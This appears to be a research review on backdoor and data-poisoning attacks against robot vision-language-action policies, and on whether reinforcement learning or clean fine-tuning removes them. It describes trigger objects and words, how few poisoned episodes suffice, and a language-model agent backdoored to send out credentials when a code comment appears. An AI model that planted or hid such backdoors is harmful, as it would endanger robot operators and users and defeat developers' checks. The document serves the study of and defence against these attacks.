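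The researchers also repeated earlier attacks on SmolVLA. *State Backdoor* produced its intended action in 86% of frames on the sorting task and 74% on the brick task. SilentDrift, designed to make the robot drift gradually off course, scored 0% on both tasks with 2% of the data poisoned, as in the original attack.

### Which attacks need access only to the data?

In 2025, *BadVLA* argued that ordinary data poisoning was ineffective for VLAs, citing the policy that never completed a task after training on triggers paired with random actions. Later studies contradict this conclusion. The random actions plausibly explain the failure, given what *State Backdoor* found about consistency.

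*BadVLA*'s own method changes the training process, so someone who only contributes demonstrations could not carry it out. It first adjusts the part of the network that processes images, so that an image with the trigger produces very different internal signals from one without it. It then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations, none of which pair the trigger with a wrong action. The robot fails because the trigger produces signals that the rest of the network was never trained to handle. On OpenVLA in simulation, the success rate was at least 93% without the trigger and at most 5% with it.

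In two studies on real robot arms, attacks worked with much less poisoned data. With three poisoned episodes in the training data, Bühler and Schutera's robot never placed its toy brick when the instruction contained the trigger word. The word always came first in the poisoned training instructions, but after training it worked equally well in the middle or at the end of an instruction.

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) poisoned five episodes, or 10% of their data, for each of two tasks on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. The attack was meant to make the robot drop an item while lifting it, and the trigger was an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the camera's view. For each combination of arm and task, the robot did its job in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts without the object, and dropped the item in 8 to 10 of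 10 when the object was present. The sample is small, but the failure is specific enough that general clumsiness is unlikely to explain it. The faulty movement also stayed within the arm's limits on speed and force, so the safety controls that enforce those limits would not have stopped it.

The table lists what each attacker needed besides the ability to edit or add demonstrations.

| Attack | During training | While the robot works |
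|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Nothing | Put the patch in the camera image; for good timing, also read the policy's outputs |
| BackdoorVLA | Nothing in principle, but the researchers chose favourable settings | Place an object and add a phrase to the instruction |
| *State Backdoor* | Nothing | Set the arm's starting pose |
| *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, SmolVLA | Nothing | Alter the joint readings at every step, plus the instruction, the images or both |
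| *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, OpenVLA | Have training repeat the poisoned episodes more often | Alter the instruction, the images or both |
| Bühler and Schutera | Nothing | Add a word to the instruction |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Place an object |
| *BadVLA* | Control the loss and the stages of training | Place an object or alter the images |

BackdoorVLA is a borderline case because its results depend partly on training choices that an attacker who only supplies data cannot make. Li and colleagues found that the attack's success rose during training and then declined, probably because further training strengthened the influence of the clean data. They therefore chose the length of training for each model, and they also chose how much of the model could change during fine-tuning. An attacker who controls neither might do worse than the reported figures.

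Kalra and colleagues, *State Backdoor*, Bühler and Schutera, and Zhang and colleagues show that access to the data alone is enough to plant a backdoor. The SmolVLA results in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* also support this, but only for predicted actions. The access needed to activate the backdoor varies more. An attacker may need no special access to place a common object or add a word, but *State Backdoor* assumes a maintenance technician who can set the arm's pose.

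The real-robot experiments also used small datasets, from about 50 to a few hundred episodes, and mostly trained each policy for a single task. This setup is closest to a developer fine-tuning a model on someone else's recordings. The experiments don't show how much poisoned data an attacker would need in the far larger datasets used to train general-purpose VLAs.

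## Does reinforcement learning repair the damage done by bad demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning with a correct reward can repair a policy that learned from bad demonstrations if the robot tries something better and the algorithm lets the policy change. This section covers damage that shows in ordinary use, such as a habit of pressing down whenever a plug's prongs catch on the rim of the socket. How much damage remains depends on how the algorithm uses the demonstrations.

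The answer also depends on whether the bad data is random or deliberately misleading, since random errors partly cancel out. Most of the experiments below used random or clumsy data, and none used human demonstrations that someone had spoiled on purpose. Nearly all ran in simulation.

### What practice can correct

The simplest method clones the demonstrations to get a policy, then trains it by reinforcement learning without them, so nothing keeps the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour. Suppose that when the prongs are on the rim, the cloned policy presses down 90% of the time, and the other 10% it slides right, which works. In 100 such moments the robot slides about ten times, and because those attempts earn more reward, each update makes sliding more likely.

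Now suppose that every demonstrator pressed down, and the cloned policy slides only once in 10,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, there is still a 90% chance that the robot has never tried sliding. The same problem arises if freeing the plug takes four slides in a row, because a policy that slides 10% of the time does that only once in 10,000 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a policy that already succeeds some of the time. *SRPO* (2025) raised a VLA's success rate from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The starting policy was mediocre, but its training data had not been corrupted.

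Policies that never succeed are harder to rescue. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) cites a study of 27 tasks on which a VLA started with a success rate of zero. Practice with random variation in the actions raised the rate on 10 of them and left the other 17 at zero. It also reduced three partly solved tasks to zero. *Venture* tried giving the robot a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, but a first pair of training runs showed no gain on tasks that started at zero. The tasks in these experiments were missing from the robot's training rather than badly demonstrated. A policy that bad demonstrations have reduced to zero should face the same obstacle, since it also has no successes to learn from.

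Reinforcement learning also corrects only what the reward measures. If a demonstrator dragged the plug across the table and scratched it, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for any insertion, dragging lowers the return only if it takes longer. A developer can therefore see a 100% success rate while the robot still drags the plug.

A fault may also survive in tasks that the robot doesn't practise. *πRL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a VLA's performance on tasks similar to the practised ones, but that the gains did not carry over well to new goals. The VLA kept the skills it had learned from demonstrations for other tasks, so it would presumably keep faults learned that way too.

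### How a penalty preserves the fault

Many algorithms penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, and the formula for the KL penalty shows what this does to a bad habit. Let the policy that presses down 90% of the time be the reference, and let the advantage of pressing be 1 lower than that of sliding. The best policy under the penalty then has

odds of pressing = (0.9 / 0.1) × exp(−1/β)

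where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the odds are 9 × 0.37, or about 3.3 to 1, so the new policy still presses down 77% of the time. At β = 0.2 they are 9 × 0.0067, or about 0.06 to 1, and pressing falls to 6%.

The result is much worse if the demonstrators made the mistake more consistently:

| β | Pressing, if the reference policy presses 90% of the time | Pressing, if it presses 99% of the time |
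|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 40% |

An advantage gap of 1 is also the largest possible when the only reward is a 1 for success. Every Q-value then lies between 0 and 1, so a gap of 1 means that one action leads straight to success and the other never succeeds. Most bad habits do less harm. Suppose that pressing down only delays the insertion, so that it takes 30 steps instead of 20. With a discount factor of 0.97, the Q-values are about 0.40 for pressing and 0.54 for not pressing, a gap of 0.14. Even at β = 0.2, the policy still presses more than 80% of the time. A penalty that lets the robot unlearn an action that prevents success can therefore preserve one that only delays it.

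Updating the reference policy after each round weakens this effect. If the gap stays at 1, five rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.2.

These figures are inferred from the formula, not measured. The closest experimental evidence comes from XQCfD, where a weak cloned policy improved only when β was low. However, that policy had learned from expert demonstrations, not bad ones.

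### Demonstrations that never leave the batch

RLPD has no such penalty, but it fills half of every batch with demonstrations. If 10% of the demonstrated steps are poisoned, they make up 5% of every batch until training ends. If 2,000 demonstrated steps, 200 of them poisoned, instead shared a single buffer with 50,000 steps of practice, the poisoned steps would make up only 0.4% of each batch on average.

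Since these steps affect the policy only through the critic, the harm depends on the rewards attached to them. For example, a recording might show the demonstrator stopping 3 millimetres short of the socket. If the last step carries a reward of 0, the critic learns that stopping there is worthless, which is useful. But developers often assume that every demonstration succeeded and give its last step a reward of 1, which teaches the critic that stopping short is a success.

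The robot's own attempts can correct a critic that overrates a bad action. If the critic overrates stopping short, for example, the policy tries it, receives no reward, and the estimate falls. Underrated actions are harder to fix, because the robot avoids them and so never finds out that they work.

Even the correction of an overrated action may not last. As the practice buffer grows, old failures make up a smaller share of each batch, while the share of poisoned successes stays the same. The action's estimated value could then gradually rise again until the robot repeats the mistake. This is an inference from the sampling rule, and no experiment here tested it.

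In *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), Basiri Azad and Boedecker describe SODA, a method that relies even more directly on demonstrations being successful. Before practice, it gives every demonstrated situation the value

V = γᵏ

where k is the number of steps left until the demonstration succeeds. A roundabout demonstration therefore gets lower values than a direct one. These values can't be too high as long as the demonstration really did succeed, since the best policy would do at least as well. Practice can then raise them.

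Basiri Azad and Boedecker tested SODA on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged figure run. They trained it with either 10 demonstrations from a fully trained policy or 10 from a policy whose training they had stopped early, when it succeeded reliably but inefficiently. SODA learned both tasks from the inferior demonstrations, but it took longer to learn to run, and its final landing performance was slightly worse. The results come from three training runs.

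This is good evidence that practice can overcome slow demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether practice can overcome wrong ones, because every demonstration reached the goal. If someone labelled a failure as a success, the calculated values would be too high. SODA also keeps drawing batches from the demonstrations during practice, so it would keep reusing the false values.

In the same two simulations, filling half of each batch with demonstrations helped little when the reward was sparse. Basiri Azad and Boedecker explain that most demonstrated steps carry no reward, so simply adding them to the batch gives the critic little to learn from. Ball and colleagues obtained strong results with RLPD, but their tasks and underlying algorithm were different.

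### When a filter lets bad actions through

The Q-filter imitates a demonstrated action only if the critic's estimate for it is higher than for the policy's own choice. This seems well suited to bad demonstrations, but the critic's estimates are mostly noise early in training. If 99 of 100 demonstrations show random movements, many of those movements will get a higher estimate than the policy's choice by chance, and the policy will be trained to imitate them. The actions that pass the filter will tend to be the ones the critic overestimates most.

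*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter in simulation with three levels of demonstration quality. The main task was to pick up an object and move it to a target, with a reward only for success. Each set had 100 demonstrations. One set contained expert demonstrations, another contained weaker ones, and a very poor set contained one expert demonstration and 99 random ones.

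The Q-filter learned well from expert demonstrations, but its performance dropped sharply as demonstration quality fell. With the very poor set, it did worse than TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that used no demonstrations. RLPD neither made full use of the expert demonstrations nor disregarded the bad ones.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, SPReD, replaces the filter's yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. It trains ten critics and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In one version, SPReD-P, the weight is the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better than the policy's:

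weight = Φ[(Q_demo − Q_policy) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_policy)]

Each Q is the average of the critics' estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose the critics rate the demonstrated action at 0.5 and the policy's action at 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each. The weight is 0.64, but it would be almost 1 if the standard deviations were 0.02. The Q-filter would imitate the action with a weight of 1 in both cases.

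A second version, SPReD-E, bases the weight on how much better the demonstrated action appears to be, relative to the spread of the critics' estimates. When the critics disagree completely, the weight approaches 0.5 in SPReD-P and 0 in SPReD-E. SPReD-P would therefore imitate good and bad demonstrations alike at half strength until the critics improve, while SPReD-E would ignore them all.

Both versions performed consistently at all three quality levels. In a separate comparison on the same task, using demonstrations that did not always succeed, the success rates after a million steps of practice were:

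| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| TD3, no demonstrations | 8% |
| Q-filter | 61% |
| RLPD | 64% |
| Q-filter with ten critics | 69% |
| SPReD-P | 83% |
| SPReD-E | 89% |

Extra critics alone raised the Q-filter's result by only eight percentage points, so most of SPReD's improvement seems to come from the gradual weights.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the weight on an inferior demonstration eventually falls to zero. The proof assumes that the critics' estimates converge to the true values, so the result still depends on sound critics. Random movements are also an easier test than poisoned demonstrations, because they have no common direction and the simulator gave each of them its true reward. An attacker could make the same mistake in every demonstration and label each one a success. This would bias all ten critics' estimates in the same way, and their agreement would look like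 certainty.

### Separating good recordings from bad without practice

Rewards can be useful even before the robot practises. In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) trained a simulated arm to open a drawer. Half of the demonstration data came from a policy that moved at random. Behaviour cloning failed on this dataset, but TD3+BC, which also uses rewards, learned a good policy from it.

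TD3+BC trains the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, while a cloning term keeps it close to the recorded actions. Cloning alone imitates the expert half and the random half of the data equally. If the expert moves 4 millimetres towards the handle in some situation, and random movements there average zero, a cloned policy that minimises the squared error moves 2 millimetres. A critic can learn from the rewards that the expert's movements open the drawer and the random ones don't.

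TD3+BC learned entirely from the recordings, so the repair did not come from practice. The experiment shows that an algorithm can use rewards to separate good data from bad when the bad data is random and the rewards are correct, but the experiment used only two training runs.

Shen and Sloth then used the TD3+BC policy as a fixed reference policy during practice. Their system, DRLR, trains a second policy alongside it and uses the critic to choose which of the two acts. DRLR reached about the same reward with the half-random dataset as with one made by adding noise to an expert's actions.

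They also warn that this arrangement could preserve a fault. DRLR evaluates the reference policy using the critic's estimates for situations in the original demonstrations. If the reference policy behaves badly in new situations, those estimates don't fall, so DRLR may keep choosing the same bad behaviour.

### Why some methods tolerated wrong rewards

TD3+BC is an offline reinforcement learning method, meaning it learns from recordings labeled with rewards, without any practice. Two studies in 2023 found that some offline methods could withstand surprisingly bad data.

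*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than cloned policies, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The same effect appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets, including some for robot arms.

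Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithms and a favourable bias in the data. Offline algorithms are designed to treat anything outside the recordings as bad, because they can't test it. The trained policy therefore tends to stay in situations that the recordings cover, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The data is favourably biased because people usually stop a recording when the robot falls or fails, so the longest recordings are often the successful ones.

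For example, in a small grid world, the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings end early if the learner touches lava, but can continue indefinitely at the key. A pessimistic algorithm treats an early end as the worst outcome, so it heads for the key even if the rewards are all zero or have the wrong sign. Cloning fails on the same data because it also copies the bad recordings.

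Li and colleagues proved that if the data has this kind of bias, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will learn a nearly optimal policy from wrong rewards. They caution that real data can be biased the other way, in which case even the right reward would fail to produce the right behaviour.

This limits how well the result protects against poisoned demonstrations, because whoever supplies the demonstrations decides what they cover. If all of them end 3 millimetres short of the socket, a policy that stays within them will end there too. The protection also weakens once the robot practises because, as Li and colleagues note, exploration takes the robot outside the data, where only a correct reward can guide it.

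In the other study, *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 30% of the steps in datasets for three simulated walking, running and hopping tasks. They altered either the observation, the action, the reward or the next observation, which together make up a recorded step. For random corruption, they mostly added noise. For adversarial corruption, they chose most of the changes with the help of trained critics to do the most harm, and they reversed the sign of the rewards.

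The table gives the average score, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert, and the average loss compared with clean data.

| Algorithm | Score, random | Loss, random | Score, adversarial | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

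Cloning lost the least, but it started from a low score. It also ignores rewards and next observations, so half of the tests could not affect it. Adversarial changes to the actions hurt it much more than random ones. On the running task, cloning scored 36.2 with random changes to the actions and 14.0 with adversarial ones.

EDAC is a strongly pessimistic method, so pessimism by itself gave little protection here. IQL did better because it trains its policy by imitation, giving more weight to recorded actions with a higher advantage. Its policy tends towards

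(how often the action appears in the data) × exp(advantage)

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the data in place of the reference policy. Corrupted actions distort the first factor, and corrupted rewards distort the second.

Yang and colleagues proved that the harm to IQL is at most ordinary imitation error plus a term proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of recorded steps and ζ is the total corruption across them. If the total corruption stays the same while the dataset grows a hundredfold, that term shrinks to a tenth. If 30% of the steps are always corrupt, ζ grows with N and the term doesn't shrink. Collecting more data therefore helps against an attacker who can supply only a limited number of recordings, but not against one who supplies a fixed share of the data.

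IQL performed poorly when next observations were corrupted. Its score on the hopping task fell to 1.3 because the false observations gave the critic a few extremely wrong targets. RIQL, the team's improved version, scored 51.5. Its most important change was to count large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, so that a few extreme targets no longer dominate training. It also rescales the observations and uses a cautious estimate from several critics.

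In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) report that even robust methods such as RIQL fail when the observations, or several elements of the data at once, are corrupt. They improved both IQL and RIQL with a training procedure that favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

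### Practising after learning from corrupted data

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, went further and let the policies practise. They used the same three simulated tasks and again added random noise to 30% of the offline data. They also corrupted the practice data with a probability of 50%. The simulated robot's observations and actions were normal during practice, but the replay buffer held false records of what had happened. Half of each batch came from the offline data, so corrupted steps made up roughly 40% of each batch.

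Averaged over the three tasks, the scores before and after practice were:

| Corrupted element | IQL before | IQL after | RIQL before | RIQL after | RPEX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 35.3 | 24.9 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| Action | 67.0 | 83.4 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 58.1 | 77.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
| Next observation | 17.6 | 15.4 | 55.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Average | 44.5 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 75.2 |

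RPEX, the team's own method, started from the same policies as RIQL. Practice improved IQL somewhat on average but made RIQL worse, although RIQL had been designed for corrupted data. With corrupted observations, practice cut RIQL's score by about half, and RPEX didn't improve on its starting point either.

He and colleagues attribute RIQL's decline to corrupted data, which makes the policy give small probabilities to many poor actions. In a test before practice, the policy takes its most probable action, so the poor ones hardly matter and it can still perform well. During practice, it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it carries out some of the poor ones and collects less useful data.

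RPEX freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. Each proposes an action, and the critic's estimates determine how likely the robot is to choose either. To this RPEX adds a term based on

(Q − V) / (probability of the action)

which is strongly negative for an action that is both unlikely and worse than average. With an advantage of −0.2, an action with a probability of 0.5 gets −0.4, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets −20. The robot then rarely carries out the poor actions that the corruption introduced.

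Part of RPEX's lead may reflect favourable settings. He et al. changed the number of updates when actions were corrupted, and the way they trained the policy when observations were corrupted. They also tuned the competing methods, but a developer wouldn't normally know which element of the data was corrupt, so couldn't choose settings this way.

A smaller test comes closest to answering this question because its practice data was clean. On the walking task, after offline training with corrupted next observations, practice raised RPEX's score from 80 to 98.9. With corrupted actions, the score rose from 85.9 to 102.5. A version without the extra term reached 94.8 and 101.8, so most of the improvement came from clean practice. But doubling the size of the noise in practice and applying it 30% of the time reduced that version's scores to 37.6 and 69.5.

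These results support the view that practice without tampering can repair the effects of random noise. They don't show whether the repair was complete, because no policy in the test had learned from clean offline data. RPEX again did best in the paper's adversarial test, but that test provides little evidence about poisoned demonstrations. It covered only the hopping task, and He and colleagues used adversarial changes during practice but random noise in the offline data.

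## Can a hidden trigger survive further training?

In several experiments, a backdoor kept most of its effect after further training. A bad habit such as pressing down on the rim shows up while the robot practises, so a correct reward can penalise it. But if a backdoor's trigger never appears during practice, the robot never performs the attacker's action and so is never penalised for it.

No published study appears to have tested reinforcement learning on a backdoored VLA. The evidence comes from fine-tuning VLAs on clean data, further training of small simulated policies, and studies of language models.

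### Why practice rarely corrects a backdoor

Suppose a robot inserts a plug in 95% of attempts but always drops it when a red cup is on the table, and that a red cup is there in one of every 100,000 episodes. Its overall success rate is

(1 − p) × S_clean + p × S_trigger

where p is 1/100,000, S_clean is 0.95 and S_trigger is 0. Removing the backdoor would raise S_trigger to 0.95, which adds about one success per 105,000 attempts. A visible habit that ruins one attempt in ten costs about 10,000 successes over the same period, so practice pushes far harder against the habit.

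The robot will probably never meet the cup at all. The chance that it appears at least once in 5,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 4.9%

The RL token robots practised for at most 1,000 episodes on any task, and over that many episodes the chance is 1%. Reaching 95% would take about 300,000 episodes, or 70 days of continuous motion at 20 seconds per episode.

Even if the cup appears repeatedly during further training, the robot might not unlearn the trigger. If the robot fails every time the cup is there, the critic learns to predict failure whenever the cup is present. Dropping the plug is then no worse than predicted, so its advantage is close to zero. As with any policy that never succeeds, the robot has to find a better action by chance before it can improve. This is an inference from how advantages work, and none of the studies below measured it.

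Further training can also keep teaching the robot a backdoor if the poisoned demonstrations stay in the replay buffer, as demonstrations do in RLPD. If the poisoned demonstrations carry a reward for success, the critic learns to rate the attacker's action highly when the trigger is present. The robot's own attempts can't correct that estimate because they don't include the trigger. This too is an inference from the sampling rule.

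### How a backdoor could fade or surface by accident

A network uses many of the same weights for normal and triggered behaviour, so training on clean data can change the response to a trigger that never appears. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate formula for one small training step on clean data:

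L_after ≈ L_before − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

L measures how badly the model predicts the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, so a low L means a strong backdoor. η is the step size. The two G terms are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss, and each gives the direction in the space of weights that increases its loss fastest. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so L rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the backdoor doesn't change.

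In the three language models tested, the product was negative when the backdoor was new, so clean training would at first weaken the backdoor. But the formula covers only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

The trigger may also turn up by chance. The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and a blue mug could be far more common in an office kitchen. Simulation can make chance encounters even more likely. If a simulator adds one of 1,000 objects to each scene at random, a particular mug will appear in about five of 5,000 episodes, and the chance that it never appears is below 1%. The simulated mug would activate the backdoor only if it looked enough like the real one.

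Random variation is much less likely to activate a trigger that combines several conditions. If the mug appears in one attempt in 1,000 and the arm independently starts in the right pose in one attempt in 1,000, both happen together in one attempt in a million. A trigger that was learned imprecisely is easier to activate. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, for example, an unrelated word often worked in place of the bracketed keyword.

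### What clean fine-tuning does to a backdoored VLA

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied an attacker who publishes a compromised VLA. Before release, their attack, INFUSE, plants a backdoor triggered by an object such as a blue mug. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations, which the attacker can neither see nor change. The researchers put an earlier attack, BadVLA, through the same process for comparison.

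The table shows attack success after the user's fine-tuning.

| Model and setting | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Average in simulation | 91.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA variant, real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

After clean fine-tuning, OpenVLA completed 54% to 68% of its tasks with BadVLA's trigger present. The figure was at most 5% in BadVLA's own paper and 93% to 97% for an unpoisoned model. Fine-tuning therefore greatly weakened BadVLA's backdoor but did not remove it.

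INFUSE lasts longer because its backdoor sits in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the arm's position and output its actions. They then compared backdoor locations in OpenVLA and found that attack success after clean fine-tuning averaged 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the parts that change most. *ATAAT* (2026), which describes another attack on VLAs, also attributes persistence to clean training barely changing the weights that hold the backdoor.

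The backdoor's location in the network can't be the whole explanation, since BadVLA also alters the image-processing part and its backdoor still fades. One possible reason is that BadVLA relies on the rest of the network being unable to handle the signals that the trigger produces, rather than teaching the robot a particular wrong action. Fine-tuning changes the rest of the network, so it could remove that weakness.

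These percentages measure task failure, not whether the robot did what the attacker wanted. They come from the BadVLA formula, which compares the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one. On the real arm, the unpoisoned model succeeded in only 29.3% of attempts on average. For putting an object into a box, an attack success rate of 88.9% means task success fell from 18% to 2%. Three of the four SpatialVLA tasks also started from low success rates, between 17% and 29%. The OpenVLA results are stronger evidence because the trigger cut task success from over 90% to 5.4% or less.

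The formula can also count general damage as an attack. For the backdoor in the changeable parts, the attack success rate was 15.3% on one set of tasks, even though the robot did slightly better with the trigger (77.5%) than without it (76.0%). The 10.8% average may therefore overstate how much of that backdoor survived the user's fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of their demonstrations and used a stricter measure, counting only the attempts that reached the attacker's goal. They fine-tuned one backdoored model, a variant of OpenVLA, on clean data and then tested it in 500 simulated episodes with the trigger and 500 without.

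| Clean fine-tuning | Attacker's goal reached, trigger present | Normal task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

After 5,000 steps of further training, the backdoor kept 85% of its original success rate, a drop of 13 percentage points. The robot also got worse at its normal task, so Huang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a general loss of skill. If that loss reduced success on both tasks by the same proportion, it would account for about 4.5 of the 13 points. The backdoor's clearest decline came in the first 1,000 steps, when normal performance hardly changed. Its later fall from 77.4% to 73.4% is small enough to be due to chance.

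Both attackers controlled how the model was trained, not just its data. INFUSE assumes the attacker has full control of the weights before release, and the 1% attack trains the normal and malicious behaviour separately before merging them. Someone who only contributes recordings to a dataset could do neither, so their backdoor may be more fragile. There is a hint of this in BackdoorVLA, the data-poisoning attack, whose success rose and then declined as training continued.

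However, backdoors planted through data alone have survived further training in smaller policies. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10% of the recorded steps for three simulated walking and hopping robots and a simulated car, pairing a trigger with a bad action and a high reward in each altered step. They trained policies on this data with nine algorithms, mostly offline reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned them on clean steps for a tenth as long as the original training.

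Before fine-tuning, showing the trigger at every twentieth step cut average performance by 17% to 39%, depending on the task. Fine-tuning changed performance when the trigger was shown by only +3.4%, +8.1%, −0.9% and +1.2% on the four tasks. The fine-tuning data had correct rewards but came from recordings, so the policies were not trained on the results of their own actions. Longer fine-tuning might have had a larger effect.

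### Further training of small simulated policies

*UNIDOOR* (2025) comes closest to directly testing whether a backdoor survives further reinforcement learning. It planted backdoors in small control policies, then trained some of them further on simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Attack success fell gradually but not to zero. A more aggressive procedure, which keeps changing the size of the training steps, reduced it faster but also ruined normal performance, which never recovered.

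The gradual decline suggests that drift occurs. These policies take a handful of numbers as input instead of camera images, so triggered and normal inputs probably share more of the network than they would in a VLA. Drift may therefore be less effective in a large model than this result suggests. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, which poisoned game-playing agents, extra training against normal opponents also had only a limited effect on the backdoor.

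*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids in two-player contests. The attacker used behaviour cloning to train each policy to lose after a trigger, here the opponent standing still for a while. The researchers then retrained the policies on 1,000 normal episodes, apparently by imitation again. The table shows how often the backdoored policy won. Normal opponents are evenly matched, so it should win at most about half its contests, and fewer where ties are common.

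| Contest | No trigger | Trigger, before retraining | Trigger, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Humanoid blocking a runner | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Humanoid sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Retraining recovered more than half of the lost wins in two contests, a fifth in another and none in the humanoid race. Training for more than twice as long again changed the results by about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suspect that the losing behavior survived because the trigger rarely occurs in normal play. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) got better results in similar contests by searching for the trigger and then including what they found in the retraining.

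### What happened in language models

Language models are a closer parallel in one respect, because developers often fine-tune a large pretrained model on demonstrations and then train it with a reward. The best-known early result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. As Zhan and colleagues summarise it, models with a hidden tendency to write insecure code kept that tendency through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

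In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives both stages of training. They used models that fix software by reading files and running commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored model sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing the problem. They tested each model on 100 inputs containing the trigger and counted how often it issued the attacker's command.

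| Model size (parameters) | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning left the remainder in place. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 inputs, that increase could be chance. An attacker can also train the model further before release to make the backdoor last. When the researchers did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

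Reinforcement learning may have disturbed the backdoor less than fine-tuning did because it mostly adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces, while fine-tuning trains the model to imitate someone else's recordings. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test. The reinforcement learning was also short and not very effective. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.7% of benchmark problems solved to 9.0%, and the largest model got slightly worse. Training that changed the models' behaviour more might also have disturbed the backdoor more.

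The parallel with robots has other limits. A physical object is a less consistent trigger than a comment in a file, so a robot's backdoor may be weaker to begin with. A robot also has to carry out the attacker's action over many physical movements, and drift could spoil any of them. On the other hand, a robot typically practises one narrow task for hundreds of episodes, so it has less chance of encountering the trigger than a model that trains on 1,600 different software problems. The language-model results make it plausible that a robot's backdoor would survive practice, but they can't show how often.

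### When the large model stays frozen

Many developers now freeze a VLA's weights during practice. This prevents the drift that could otherwise weaken a backdoor, so the VLA responds to a trigger the same way after practice as it did before.

In the RL token method, the frozen VLA still handles the easier stages of a task alone, so a backdoor that acts in those stages would work as before. The outcome is harder to predict once the small actor takes over. A trigger could alter the VLA's proposed actions, the RL token or both. The actor has learned in practice to stay near the proposed actions, so it would probably follow bad ones at least partly. It might also correct them, but practice without the trigger would not have trained it to do so.

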